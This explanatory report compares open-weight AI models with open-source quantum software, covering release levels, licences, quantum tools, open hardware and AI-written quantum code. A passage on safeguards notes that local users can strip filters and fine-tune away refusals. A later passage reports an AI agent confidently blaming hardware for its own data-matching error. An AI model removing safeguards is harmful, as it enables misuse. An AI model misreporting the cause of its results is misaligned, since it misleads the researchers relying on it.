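# Open-source quantum software and open AI models: benefits and risks of wide access

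## What does "open" mean for an AI model and for a quantum computer?

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, run, change and share. Fingerhuth, Babej and Wittek (2018), in *Open source software in quantum computing*, trace the movement to 1983, when the programmer Richard Stallman announced the GNU Project in response to companies that hid their code. People now also use the word "open" in quantum computing and AI. Companies and universities publish most of the software for programming quantum computers, which calculate with quantum states instead of ordinary bits. AI developers, many of them Chinese, publish language models that anyone can download and run. Supporters expect this to spread innovation and power, while critics answer that it also equips attackers and that nobody can undo it. The strength of each argument depends on what the developer releases, which differs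 considerably between the two fields.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program turns a user's text into numbers, runs them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every word fragment that might come next. It picks one of these fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

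A computer sets the weights automatically during training. It runs the model on enormous quantities of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the fragment that actually came next. Everything the model learns to do, from using French grammar to writing code, is stored in these numbers. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

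Fine-tuning continues a model's training in the same way, starting from the finished weights and using a much smaller set of examples. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, imagine engineers who train a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes like him. This takes little computing compared with the original training, but the largest models still require powerful equipment. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, put the memory needed to fully fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B at 3.25 terabytes, about four times the amount needed to hold the model.

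A popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns only a correction to them. For a table of weights with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, a full correction would hold 100 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation writes the correction as the product of two thin tables, say 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, which leaves 320,000 numbers to learn. The result may be somewhat worse than full fine-tuning, but far more people can afford it.

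Developers use fine-tuning to make models refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes safeguards like this, which are built into the weights, from safeguards that operate around the model. To build safeguards into the weights, developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, reward answers that human raters approve of, and train the model to resist known tricks for bypassing its refusals. Around the model, they run separate programs on their own servers to screen inputs and outputs, and they close the accounts of people who misuse the service.

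A model download includes only what is in the weights. Someone who runs the model at home can leave out the filters and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, the same procedure that added them. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, warns that users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the change.

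### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts five years of AI releases into six levels of openness, although people tend to speak of AI as either open or closed.

Nobody outside the company can use the most closed systems. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher began this way, and the public saw only selected results. Staged release comes next. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners. Hosted access lets people use a model through a website or app, as with ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, while the model stays on the company's machines. Access through an application programming interface (API) lets customers connect their own software to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it remotely, while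 the company can still log activity and limit the rate of requests. A downloadable model runs on the user's own hardware. A fully open release also includes the training data, code and documentation, as with BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers in the BigScience project built in public.

People usually also call a model "closed" when it is available only through a hosted service or an API, since the developer keeps the weights. GPT and Claude are closed in this looser sense, although hundreds of millions of people can use them.

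Staged release doesn't quite fit the scale, because it describes timing. A staged model ends up at another level; GPT-2, for example, was released in stages and is now an ordinary download. Gating, where the developer vets each user, can be applied at different levels, but it works much better at some than at others. A company that hosts a gated model can revoke a user's access, while one that offers a gated download has to trust every recipient not to pass the files on. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

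Developers still stage releases, but over shorter periods. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai withheld the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It then released the weights to everyone. In September the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, showed 442,064 downloads and did not require users to request access.

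### Is a downloadable model open source?

AI models described as "open" usually aren't open source according to the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. Under its *Open Source AI Definition*, published in 2024, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also supply what people need to exercise those freedoms: the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

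The last requirement, on data, caused most of the argument. The definition asks for information about all the data, but for the data itself only where the developer may legally share it. For public or purchasable data, the developer must say where to get it. For data that can't be shared, such as medical records, a detailed description is enough. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to the tiny niche of models that developers can train on open data alone. Critics want all of the data because outsiders cannot fully reproduce or check a system without it. They are right about reproduction. A hospital with its own patient records could use the description to build a similar model, but it could not verify the original. The Open Source Initiative more or less accepts this, saying that its rule enables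 reproducibility without requiring it.

Volunteers tried the definition out on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. BLOOM landed in between: it would probably have passed with different licence terms. That is an instructive case, since Solaiman puts BLOOM at the fully open end of the gradient. The gradient tracks which parts of a system people can get hold of, whereas the definition also looks at what the licence lets them do. (The Open Source Initiative treats these results as trials and does not certify models.)

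Meta's Llama falls short of open source because of both its licence and its missing training data. Nobel and colleagues point out that the Llama 3.2 licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited certain uses. Either restriction disqualifies it, but Meta could fix both with a few edits. The missing training data is a deeper problem. Outsiders who have only the weights can adjust Llama, but they cannot retrain it from scratch or move it to a different architecture, the pattern in which the weights combine. The weights are a lossy compression of the training data, and nobody can reliably recover the data from them.

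The same gap limits how people cooperate. In an open-source software project, a stranger can find a faulty line, correct it and send the correction to the maintainers, who review changes. A model's weights contain no lines of code to correct in this way. People publish many fine-tuned versions of open models, but most of these remain separate from the original and do not improve it.

Most of today's prominent downloadable models fall short of the definition because they lack the data recipe it requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included one. Licences vary more. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, two standard licences that allow nearly any use. Other licences carry conditions. Moonshot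 AI's Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model once their revenue passes $20 million, and GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Lambert does not count such licences as open source, and notes that courts have tested few of their terms.

A standard licence on the weights doesn't make a model open source either. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, but the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that this does not mean they meet its definition of open source AI. The models that Lambert does call open source come mainly from research groups: Ai2's OLMo (which he helped build), Hugging Face's SmolLM, and Marin. Nvidia's Nemotron is somewhere in the middle because much of its data is published, but not all.

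Few leading developers follow this definition, so it is fair to ask whether it still matters. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says it "did not gain support" and prefers schemes that grade each part of a release. Usage has also shifted towards "open-weight", which implies less openness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. Whether the weights can be downloaded is probably what matters for misuse, because a person needs only the weights and a way to run them, but the data missing from such releases matters a great deal for science and for who can build the next model.

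### Qubits, circuits and simulators

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a combination of the two, described by two numbers called amplitudes, *a* for 0 and *b* for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|², which add up to one. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel. A quantum algorithm is designed so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up. This works for some problems but not for many others.

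To use such an algorithm, a programmer writes it as a quantum circuit, a sequence of elementary operations, called gates, that each act on one or a few qubits. A compiler translates the circuit into the gates that a particular machine can perform. Fingerhuth and colleagues give the example of a gate that acts on two qubits with no physical connection. The compiler inserts operations that swap qubits until the two are neighbours, applies the gate, and swaps them back. This makes the circuit longer, and every added gate is another chance of error.

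Qubits are counted as either physical or logical because they are prone to errors. A physical qubit is a device, such as a tiny superconducting circuit or a single trapped atom, and is easily disturbed. A logical qubit spreads one qubit of information over many physical ones so that the machine can detect and correct errors as it runs. Magne, a computer with hardware by Atom Computing, is planned for delivery in 2027. It is to have 1,200 physical qubits and 50 logical ones, a ratio of 24 to 1. The ratio depends on how reliable the devices are and how long the calculation has to run. Shor's algorithm, which would break much of today's public-key cryptography, needs far more than 50 logical qubits.

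Anyone can also run a quantum circuit without a quantum computer by using a simulator, an ordinary program that tracks all the amplitudes. A register of *n* qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, so each extra qubit doubles the memory and work required. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 30 qubits take about 17 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold, while 50 qubits take about 18 million gigabytes. Shortcuts exist for circuits with a special structure, but in general simulators are useful for learning and testing, and reach their limit well below the sizes at which a quantum computer would be worth having.

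### The layers of a quantum computer

A quantum computer has several layers, and a company can open one and close the next.

Algorithms are the top layer of a quantum computer's software, and researchers mostly publish them in papers. The programming kit and the compiler sit below them. IBM's Qiskit and Google's Cirq, two of the best-known kits, both carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Visible code is not always open source in quantum computing either. A 2018 survey by Fingerhuth and colleagues left out Microsoft's Q# because most of it came under custom terms that the Open Source Initiative did not recognise.

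The next layer down is device control, where software turns an instruction such as "apply this gate to these two qubits" into microwave or laser pulses of a precise shape and length, using fresh measurements of each qubit's behavior. The control electronics and the hardware itself sit below that, and companies generally don't publish their designs. One exception is Open Quantum Design, a non-profit that announced an open-source trapped-ion computer in January 2025, though by May 2026 it was still building reference designs and not yet running jobs for outside users. For most people, access to a finished machine means sending circuits over the internet and waiting in a shared queue, or paying to reserve time.

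IBM is the clearest example of these layers changing separately. For several years its customers could shape the control pulses themselves, but on February 3, 2025, IBM removed that ability from all its quantum processors. Malarchick (2026), whose *Measuring Control-Plane Openness in Near-Term Quantum Computing* grades thirteen vendors on how open this layer is, points out that Qiskit's licence did not change. IBM's replacement covers the most common uses at a higher level, but researchers who had published experiments with custom pulses can no longer repeat them on IBM machines, even though their code is still free to copy. Google never offered public pulse control, and outsiders reach its processors only through research collaborations, although Cirq is as open as Qiskit.

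### What a download gives, and what a provider can take back

A person who downloads an open-weight model and has the computing power to run it can use it to answer questions and write code on a machine that no one else can see. The barrier is mostly money, and running a somewhat weaker model does not take much. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish what is available from what is accessible, and in early 2025 they estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $200,000, even at reduced numerical precision. DeepSeek v3 needed $256,000 of chips. Servers and electricity were extra. But a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model ran on a personal computer, and users can rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. By September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall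 leader on an index by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, and the best that fits on a single chip scored twenty-three points below.

Downloading Qiskit gives a person software tools, but running circuits too large for a simulator also requires a quantum processor, which only a small number of organisations operate. Those organisations receive the circuits that customers want to run and can turn customers away. A developer of open-weight models has no comparable chance to check or refuse uses after release. However, if someone publishes a better quantum attack on cryptography today, whoever controls a large enough machine in the future can use it.

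A provider, or a government with power over it, can end access to anything that runs on the provider's computers. Nolan writes in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that a US Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers in June 2026. Providers and governments can likewise revoke cloud access to quantum processors, or to a single feature such as IBM's pulse control.

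Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. After release, the developer also can't see how people use the model, and if it finds a flaw, its correction reaches only those who choose to install it. Licences are hard to enforce on copies held on private machines. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models said that it might restrict use remotely, but it has no practical way to do so on a disconnected computer. A developer can still change the next version. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026 and added its security-review condition with GLM-5.3 two months later, but everyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 still had that version.

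Much of what users want from an open model is the same permanence that worries critics. Solaiman and colleagues note that people who run a model locally can keep the same version for as long as they like and don't depend on anyone else for access. A hospital or laboratory that relies on a hosted model can't be sure of either.

| Type of release | Can users inspect it? | Can they change it? | Can they run it privately? | Can they lose access? |
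|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed AI model, through an app or API | Only by testing its answers | Only by fine-tuning, if the developer offers it | No | Yes |
| Open-weight AI model | The weights, but usually not the training data | Yes, by fine-tuning | Yes, with enough computing power | Not to a saved copy |
| Open-source AI | Yes, including information about the data | Yes, including by retraining | Yes, with enough computing power | Not to a saved copy |
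| Open quantum software | Yes | Yes | Small circuits only, on a simulator | Not to a saved copy |
| Quantum computer in the cloud | Only what the vendor documents | Their own circuits, and on some machines the pulses | No | Yes |
| Published quantum algorithm | Yes | Yes | Only with a large enough quantum computer | No |

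## What has open release done for quantum computing?

Open release has given quantum programmers a common set of free tools that anyone can build on. It has changed the machines much less, and most of their inner layers remain closed. Several researchers argue that opening those layers would lower costs and speed up progress. Their argument is plausible, but it relies more on reasoning and examples from other industries than on measurements.

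### Why the software became open

Physicists shared code for simulating quantum systems before companies put quantum computers online. QuTiP, a Python toolbox for calculating how noise from the surroundings disturbs a quantum system, came out in 2012. *Open Hardware in Quantum Technology* (Shammah, Saha Roy and colleagues, 2023) describes several later tools that build on it. Fingerhuth and colleagues think open source suits science because it lets others repeat a result. They say attempts to do so usually fail because the paper left out details of the methods, data or code.

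Companies also released free software to attract developers. By 2018 several of them were selling time on quantum computers, but few people knew how to program one. People can learn on a free programming kit, and some go on to contribute code without pay or to work for the company. Fingerhuth and colleagues compare this with machine learning, where free frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch drew developers towards the companies behind them. Giving the kit away also costs a hardware company little, since users still need its machines.

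Classiq, a quantum software company, has no machine to sell and makes a different choice about what to keep proprietary. According to the Linux Professional Institute's *Quantum Computing*, it publishes a library of quantum algorithms with more than 200 contributors but keeps its compiler proprietary. Improving the free library makes customers want the compiler more. At the University of Osaka, an open licence also avoided a difficult decision about who should own OQTOPUS, the university's software for running quantum computers in the cloud, which combines its own work with that of Fujitsu and the research institute RIKEN.

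### What the main tools do

The first version of IBM's Qiskit dates from 2017, according to IBM (2024). Qiskit lets a programmer write a circuit in Python, compile it for a particular machine, and run it on a quantum processor or a simulator. Google's Cirq does much the same job but works at a lower level, letting the programmer choose which physical qubit each gate acts on and at which step. This control matters on noisy machines because some qubits are more error-prone than others.

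PennyLane, from the Canadian company Xanadu, lets people train a circuit roughly the way they train a neural network. Some gates have an adjustable angle θ, so the average measured result is a function *f*(θ). For many common gates, the slope of *f* is exactly [*f*(θ + π/2) − *f*(θ − π/2)]/2. PennyLane can therefore find the slope by running the circuit at two shifted angles, then adjust θ in the direction that improves the result.

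Stim simulates quantum error correction. Research in this area may need thousands of qubits, far more than an ordinary simulator can handle. Most error-correction circuits use only Clifford gates, a restricted family that can be simulated with a table of about 4*n*² bits instead of 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 1,000 qubits, the table takes up half a megabyte. Stim uses this shortcut to simulate many runs with random errors and measure how often correction fails. Another version of the Shammah paper, *Open Hardware Solutions in Quantum Technology* (2023), mentions researchers who used Stim to simulate new designs for superconducting qubits. The shortcut fails for circuits with many non-Clifford gates, such as Toffoli gates, so Stim cannot run Shor's algorithm at a useful size.

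### Who takes part

The number of people writing quantum software has grown quickly. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of Quantum Software Repositories* (Upadhyay and Chhetri, 2025) examined more than 21,000 projects by over 10,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Since 2017, the number of projects had tripled and the number of contributors had risen by 150 percent. Some of these projects are probably minor, since Fingerhuth and colleagues warn that people also use such sites to store prototypes and toy examples. It is difficult to say how much of the growth is due to open code, because IBM and others put real machines online in the same period, and governments and investors spent heavily on the field.

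In the best-known projects, participation was narrow at first. Shaydulin, Thomas and Rodeghero (2019), in *Making Quantum Computing Open*, collected data on 148 contributors to Qiskit, Cirq and the software of the hardware company Rigetti. All the top contributors to each project worked for the company behind it. Of the people who had made more than ten changes, 61 percent had a PhD. A survey by the same researchers suggested wider interest, since only 30 percent of respondents worked for a company centred on quantum computing. But they recruited respondents through company chat channels and contributors' email addresses, so the sample may not represent users in general.

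These figures are now seven years old, and some newer projects have worked harder to bring people in. Classiq says many of its early contributions came from southern Asia. *Independent, systematic, reproducible and open-source quantum benchmarking with metriq-gym* (Shammah, 2025) reports that the Unitary Foundation, a non-profit that supports open quantum technology, has given small grants to more than 100 teams in 31 countries. Both organisations are describing their own programmes, and neither account shows how many of these people would have entered the field anyway.

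Evidence that open tools raised research output is even weaker. Shammah and colleagues write that open software "substantially increased the number of users of quantum computers", but give no numbers. *Bibliometric analysis of topic structure in quantum computation and quantum algorithm research* (2022) found that the gap between the United States and other countries was narrowing and that research was becoming more international. Free software may well have helped, but so would national funding programmes, and the study did not separate their effects. A proper test would compare similar research groups with and without access to the tools, which is hard when the tools are free to everyone.

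### Which layers stay closed

Malarchick's study of thirteen vendors covers the device-control layer, which sits between a quantum circuit and the electronics that run it. The study gives each vendor six grades and no total score, because a vendor can be open in one respect and closed in another. The grades are based on public documents available by May 1, 2026.

Malarchick defined each level in advance. Pulse access is open only if any user can set the shape of the control signal sample by sample. It is partial if users can change the height and length of a ready-made pulse but not its detailed shape. Calibration data is open only if the vendor publishes each device's measurements on a known schedule and in a documented format, and keeps old measurements available. The counts below merge the intermediate levels.

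| Question | Open | In between | Closed | Not graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can users shape the control pulses? | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Does the vendor publish calibration data? | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Does it document how the software connects to the control electronics? | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Can users reserve time and respond to measurements in real time? | 0 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Do results carry enough information to compare them with later runs? | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
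| Does the programming kit have an open licence? | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All the open grades were for pulse access or the licence. IQM, Rigetti and Pasqal were the most open, with two open grades and four partial ones each. PsiQuantum, which is working towards a million-qubit machine, was closed on all six questions. The type of hardware does not seem to determine how open a company is. Pasqal and Atom Computing both build their qubits from neutral atoms, but Atom Computing was closed on four questions.

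To test the grades, Malarchick removed them from the file and had an AI assistant grade the vendors again from the cited pages, 39 days after the cutoff. Of 70 grades, the assistant reproduced 29, disagreed with 6 and found too little evidence to decide the other 35. In 16 of those 35 cases, cited pages had disappeared, moved or returned no readable text. Malarchick reports 83 percent agreement, counting only the grades the assistant could decide. Across all 70, agreement was 41 percent. The definitions look fairly clear where evidence exists, but half of the grades could not be confirmed from the catalogue's own citations. After two disagreements, over pulse access at IBM and Google, Malarchick refined the definitions in a way that left the original grades unchanged. Using a second human grader would have been a stronger test.

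The grades show that several mid-sized vendors are more open than IBM, but they don't establish Malarchick's further claim that mid-sized vendors have been opening up while the largest ones close. IBM's removal of pulse control is the only change with a confirmed date. Oxford Quantum Circuits (OQC) has offered pulse access since 2022, and Malarchick could not determine when IQM's became public.

Malarchick examined five of the papers whose experiments nobody can repeat on IBM machines since the company removed pulse control. Other vendors' machines could host something equivalent for four of the five, although one of these uses a way of coupling qubits that only OQC's hardware closely matches. The fifth experiment kept adjusting its pulses in response to measurements, and no vendor in the study gives the public the real-time control this requires. Malarchick also rewrote one experiment for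 Rigetti's machines and found that Rigetti's software could read the program, but did not run it on hardware. The five selected papers show a real loss for researchers, but not how much of the literature it affects.

IBM argues that most people who used pulse control were modifying a few standard gates, and that its newer gates let them do this more simply. Pulse control is also hard to support, and a badly shaped pulse can damage equipment. Malarchick accepts much of this for ordinary customers, but replies that the minority who need pulses write a disproportionate share of the methods papers that everyone else relies on. That seems plausible given how experimental fields develop, though the study doesn't count those papers.

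### The case for open hardware

Shammah and colleagues want openness to extend to hardware, by which they mean chip-design software, factories, control systems and access to working machines. One of their examples is KQCircuits, a free library from IQM that lets engineers describe a superconducting chip as code. When an engineer changes the size of a component, the program redraws the layout and produces the files for the photomask, the stencil used in manufacturing. Other groups don't have to write the same software, and IQM can still keep its best chip designs secret.

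Even with free design software, engineers still rely heavily on expensive proprietary simulators such as Ansys HFSS to predict how a chip will behave, and they then need a factory to make it. *Open Hardware Solutions in Quantum Technology* therefore calls for shared foundries and for testbeds, which are machines that let outside researchers work with every layer of the system. The US Department of Energy funds two testbeds, one with trapped ions at Sandia National Laboratories and one with superconducting qubits at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Running a public service takes so much work that few university laboratories put their own devices online.

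More testbeds have opened since. The University of Queensland launched a $10.8 million testbed in August 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Queensland opens Australia's first quantum testbed*). It has five qubits, which any laptop can simulate because they have only 32 amplitudes, so its users gain experience with real, noisy hardware rather than extra computing power.

### The economics of an open quantum computer

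The business scholar Francesco Bova and the physicist Roger Melko make the most detailed argument for a fully open machine in *The Economics of an Open-Source Quantum Computer* (2025). They argue that quantum companies keep their designs secret because they depend on investors who expect a substantial return, and that this secrecy raises everyone's costs. A startup that sells error-correction software, for instance, may have no quantum computer to test it on, while companies that own one hesitate to let the startup look inside. Skilled workers are scarce and expensive, partly because newcomers have no access to machines on which to practise. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Push for Open-Source Quantum Tools to Break Critical Industry Bottlenecks* (2025) reports the same case from the pair's article in *Nature Reviews Physics*, where they acknowledge that the upper layers of software already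 have several competing open projects.

Their model treats a quantum computer as a stack of *K* layers, with *N* possible approaches to each. If a builder can combine any approach with any other, there are *N*ᴷ possible machines. Five layers with ten approaches each give 10⁵, or 100,000. Some choices constrain others. For example, atomic qubits require laser control, which cuts the number of possible atomic machines from 10,000 to 1,000. The total still grows very quickly with the number of layers, and a company can usually afford to pursue only one combination.

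Bova and Melko expect an open computer to help by

- producing a shared version of one layer, such as a compiler that works on all hardware, which would leave four layers to choose and 10,000 combinations;
- providing a public machine for benchmarks, which might rule out two approaches in every layer and leave 8⁵, or 32,768;
- training more workers and so lowering wages, which might let a company pursue two approaches per layer, giving it 2⁵, or 32, combinations to try.

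They conclude that an open project could help its commercial rivals, at least until the technology matures, and might even help one of them finish first. This reasoning is useful, but the numbers are illustrative and the conclusion is very sensitive to them. If benchmarks leave 32,768 combinations and a company tries 32, it covers one in 1,024, nearly a hundred times better than one in 100,000. If benchmarks rule out only one approach per layer and the company still tries a single combination, it covers one in 59,049, less than twice as good as one in 100,000.

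The figure of 100,000 combinations matters mainly when layers affect one another's performance. If they did not, a company could test ten approaches in each of five layers separately, using only 50 tests. But when layers do affect one another, a result from one open machine is weaker evidence of how the same approach would perform in a different machine. A compiler that does badly with trapped ions might do well with superconducting qubits. A poor score for the whole machine could also reflect poor engineering rather than a bad approach.

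The model also lacks figures that the argument about wages depends on. Two approaches in each of five layers means ten development projects instead of five, before anyone assembles a complete computer, and much of the money goes on equipment. The open project would also have to hire some of the same scarce engineers. Investors might put less into private companies if they expected a free competitor later. Bova and Melko mention that later competition but don't model its effect on investment now. Both list Open Quantum Design, the non-profit building an open machine, as an affiliation, and Melko is one of its founders. Their predictions about cost and speed could still be right, and someone could test them once an open machine is running.

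### Open Quantum Design

Open Quantum Design began in 2024 and grew out of eight years of hardware work at the University of Waterloo in Canada. It uses lasers to control trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in a vacuum by electric fields. In a January 2025 press release, which The Quantum Insider published, the organisation announced "the launch" of an open-source computer, but the parts have arrived gradually. *A platform for open-source quantum computing* (Lau and Malliaros, January 2026) reported that a compiler called Catalyst could translate PennyLane programs directly into control signals for the machine, and described this as a step towards a fully open system.

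Two months later the organisation published design files for its ion trap and for the optical boards that deliver the laser light, according to The Quantum Insider's *OQD reveals open-source quantum hardware repository* (2026). The organisation says it has tested the designs for structure, materials and temperature stability. That could save another laboratory much trial and error, although it would also need vacuum equipment, lasers and people who know how to align them.

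In August 2026 the South Korean company SDT agreed to manufacture trapped-ion processors from the open designs, according to Quantum Computing Report. A working copy built outside Waterloo would be much better evidence for open hardware than anything so far, particularly if SDT published what the copy cost and how much help it needed from the original designers. Access to the Waterloo machine is narrower than Bova and Melko assume in their economic model, where anyone in the market can take part. Open Quantum Design signs up organisations rather than individual users, and gives those partners full access to the system and a say in its direction.

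## Can open quantum software stay reliable as AI writes more of it?

Most people who run circuits through Qiskit or PennyLane never read the underlying code. They rely on the maintainers to have checked it, and AI tools now let almost anyone send those maintainers plausible-looking changes. Li, Chase and colleagues argue in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) that methods for checking quantum code have to improve along with methods for generating it. Most of the team works at the Unitary Foundation, which runs the events and the survey the paper draws on.

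They measured public code repositories and compared quantum projects with established scientific libraries such as NumPy. They also examined five years of records, covering 110 repositories, from unitaryHACK, the Foundation's annual hackathon, where projects attach small cash rewards to open tasks. They used the Foundation's 2026 survey as well, which had 1,691 respondents when they took their data on October 26. People chose whether to take part and could skip questions, so the percentages describe an engaged part of the community and may not hold for everyone who writes quantum code.

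### What AI does in quantum software

Of the 917 people who answered the survey's question about AI, 715 (78 percent) used it for quantum tasks, ranging from reading papers to calibrating hardware.

Some of these tools write code, such as IBM's Qiskit Code Assistant, which IBM trained further on Qiskit programs and tutorials. Others work inside the software, such as IBM's learned methods for choosing which qubits a compiler should swap. AlphaQubit, a neural network from Google, uses the error signals from an error-corrected quantum computer to identify what went wrong. On data from Google's Sycamore processor, it made fewer mistakes than the standard matching method.

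These uses differ in how easily someone can check the result. Researchers can run a decoder like AlphaQubit on recorded data and count its failures, and they can try a new control pulse on a real qubit. A change to a programming library has no such score, so somebody has to decide whether the new code does the right thing for every input a user might give it.

AI models also have less quantum code to learn from. Li and colleagues found that 6,864 public files import the median quantum library, compared with about 1.6 million for the median comparison library. Some quantum libraries also change quickly. Qiskit announced an average of 56.8 feature retirements a year, compared with 11 for NumPy, so a model may well call functions that no longer exist. That mistake usually stops the program, and an agent that can look up the current documentation can fix it. Version problems are worse when the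 program keeps running. When converting circuits from Qiskit, an older release of Amazon's Braket software dropped barriers, which tell a compiler not to simplify across a certain point. This raised benchmark scores, presumably because the compiler could then remove gates that the benchmark was supposed to run.

### Why quantum code is hard to check

A programmer usually tests code by running it on an input with a known answer. For a quantum circuit, the known answer often comes from an exact simulation, which becomes impractical beyond a few tens of qubits. Running the circuit on a real quantum computer doesn't reliably show whether the code is correct either, because noise in the machine also produces wrong answers.

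Li and colleagues found 13,109 qubit counts written as plain numbers in the test code of Qiskit, PennyLane and Cirq. The median was two qubits, and 98.9 percent were 20 or fewer. Much of this is sensible, because one or two qubits are enough to check that a gate has the right matrix. The figures also probably make testing look somewhat worse than it is, because the search missed sizes set through variables and developers often test large error-correction circuits in specialised tools such as Stim. But size matters most for simulators, and 96.9 percent of the sizes in simulation tests were also 20 or fewer.

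A bug in Qiskit Aer, the simulator that accompanies Qiskit, shows that small tests can miss errors that appear only with more qubits. In April 2024 a user reported that two of the simulator's methods gave correct measurement samples for 64 qubits but incorrect ones for 65, with no error message. Both methods can simulate far more qubits than usual because they don't store all the amplitudes. One uses the shortcut for Clifford circuits, and the other, called matrix product state, compresses states whose qubits are only weakly entangled.

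The cause is probably related to how processors handle bits, in groups of 64 called words. Measuring 64 qubits gives 64 zeros and ones, which fill one word. A 65th result needs a second word and code to keep track of both. Tests on 64 or fewer qubits never reach that code. Qiskit's *Release Notes* list a fix to the way Aer set aside space for samples above 63 qubits, which is consistent with this explanation.

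A simple test could have checked the 65-qubit case without storing all 2⁶⁵ amplitudes, which would take about 590 billion gigabytes. A short Clifford circuit can entangle 65 qubits so that measuring them gives all 0s or all 1s, with equal probability. Any sample that mixes 0s and 1s is therefore wrong. Li and colleagues recommend adding tests like this just above the sizes at which a program starts to work differently.

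Other bugs are unrelated to size. *QuSema* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Qiskit's controlled-U gate, which has adjustable angles θ, φ and λ. The code swapped φ and λ, which affects only two entries in the gate's matrix, *e*^(iφ) sin(θ/2) and −*e*^(iλ) sin(θ/2). A two-qubit test can reveal the mistake, but it passes whenever φ equals λ or sin(θ/2) is zero, and a programmer who picks simple values for the angles can easily hit one of these cases.

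### How people check what AI writes

Of the 621 people who told the Foundation how they verify AI-generated code, 79 percent review it by hand and 60 percent run automated tests. Only 17 percent use formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets a specification, and 5 percent don't check the code. People could choose more than one answer.

Among respondents, 83 percent agreed that AI made their quantum work more efficient and effective, but only 59 percent agreed that the code it generated was accurate. Both can be true because a flawed draft can still save time if its user finds the flaws, but the quality of the software then depends on how well that person reviews the code. Users may also misjudge the time they save. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced developers took longer with AI help but believed it had made them faster. The experiment used tools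 from early 2025, which have improved a great deal since, so its result on speed may no longer hold.

Carefully reading what an AI writes can require a physicist. Dalyac, Dauphin and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows*, had an AI agent plan and run experiments on two cloud quantum computers made by Pasqal, where most of them work. The agent's first task was to repeat a well-known 2019 result, and it had jobs running in under an hour after three prompts.

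In a second experiment, the agent was supposed to show that excited atoms formed a particular repeating pattern. Instead, it measured the average number of excited atoms, which can be the same with or without the pattern. The researchers needed 43 exchanges to get the experiment right. In a third, many results seemed to break the rules of the problem, and the agent confidently blamed a hardware fault. It had actually matched results to the wrong atoms, because the atoms and the measured bits were listed in different orders. Both programs ran normally, and only an expert's review revealed the mistakes. Ordinary software tests would probably have missed the first mistake, because the code calculated the average correctly.

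### The load on maintainers

Maintainers have to settle whatever automated tests can't, and many projects have very few maintainers. Li and colleagues cite a study by Lara-Martín and Pérez-Castillo, which found that 81.7 percent of the public quantum repositories surveyed depended on a single contributor. Many of these are probably small research or practice projects. The most popular tools have larger teams, but those teams are still much smaller than the lists of contributors suggest. In *Repositories, Contributors, and Continuity*, Gierisch, Hoess and colleagues (2026) counted the core developers who together made at least 80 percent of a project's changes. Qiskit had 33 core developers among 661 contributors, and PennyLane had 25 among 223. XACC, a framework that began in a research laboratory, had two among 24.

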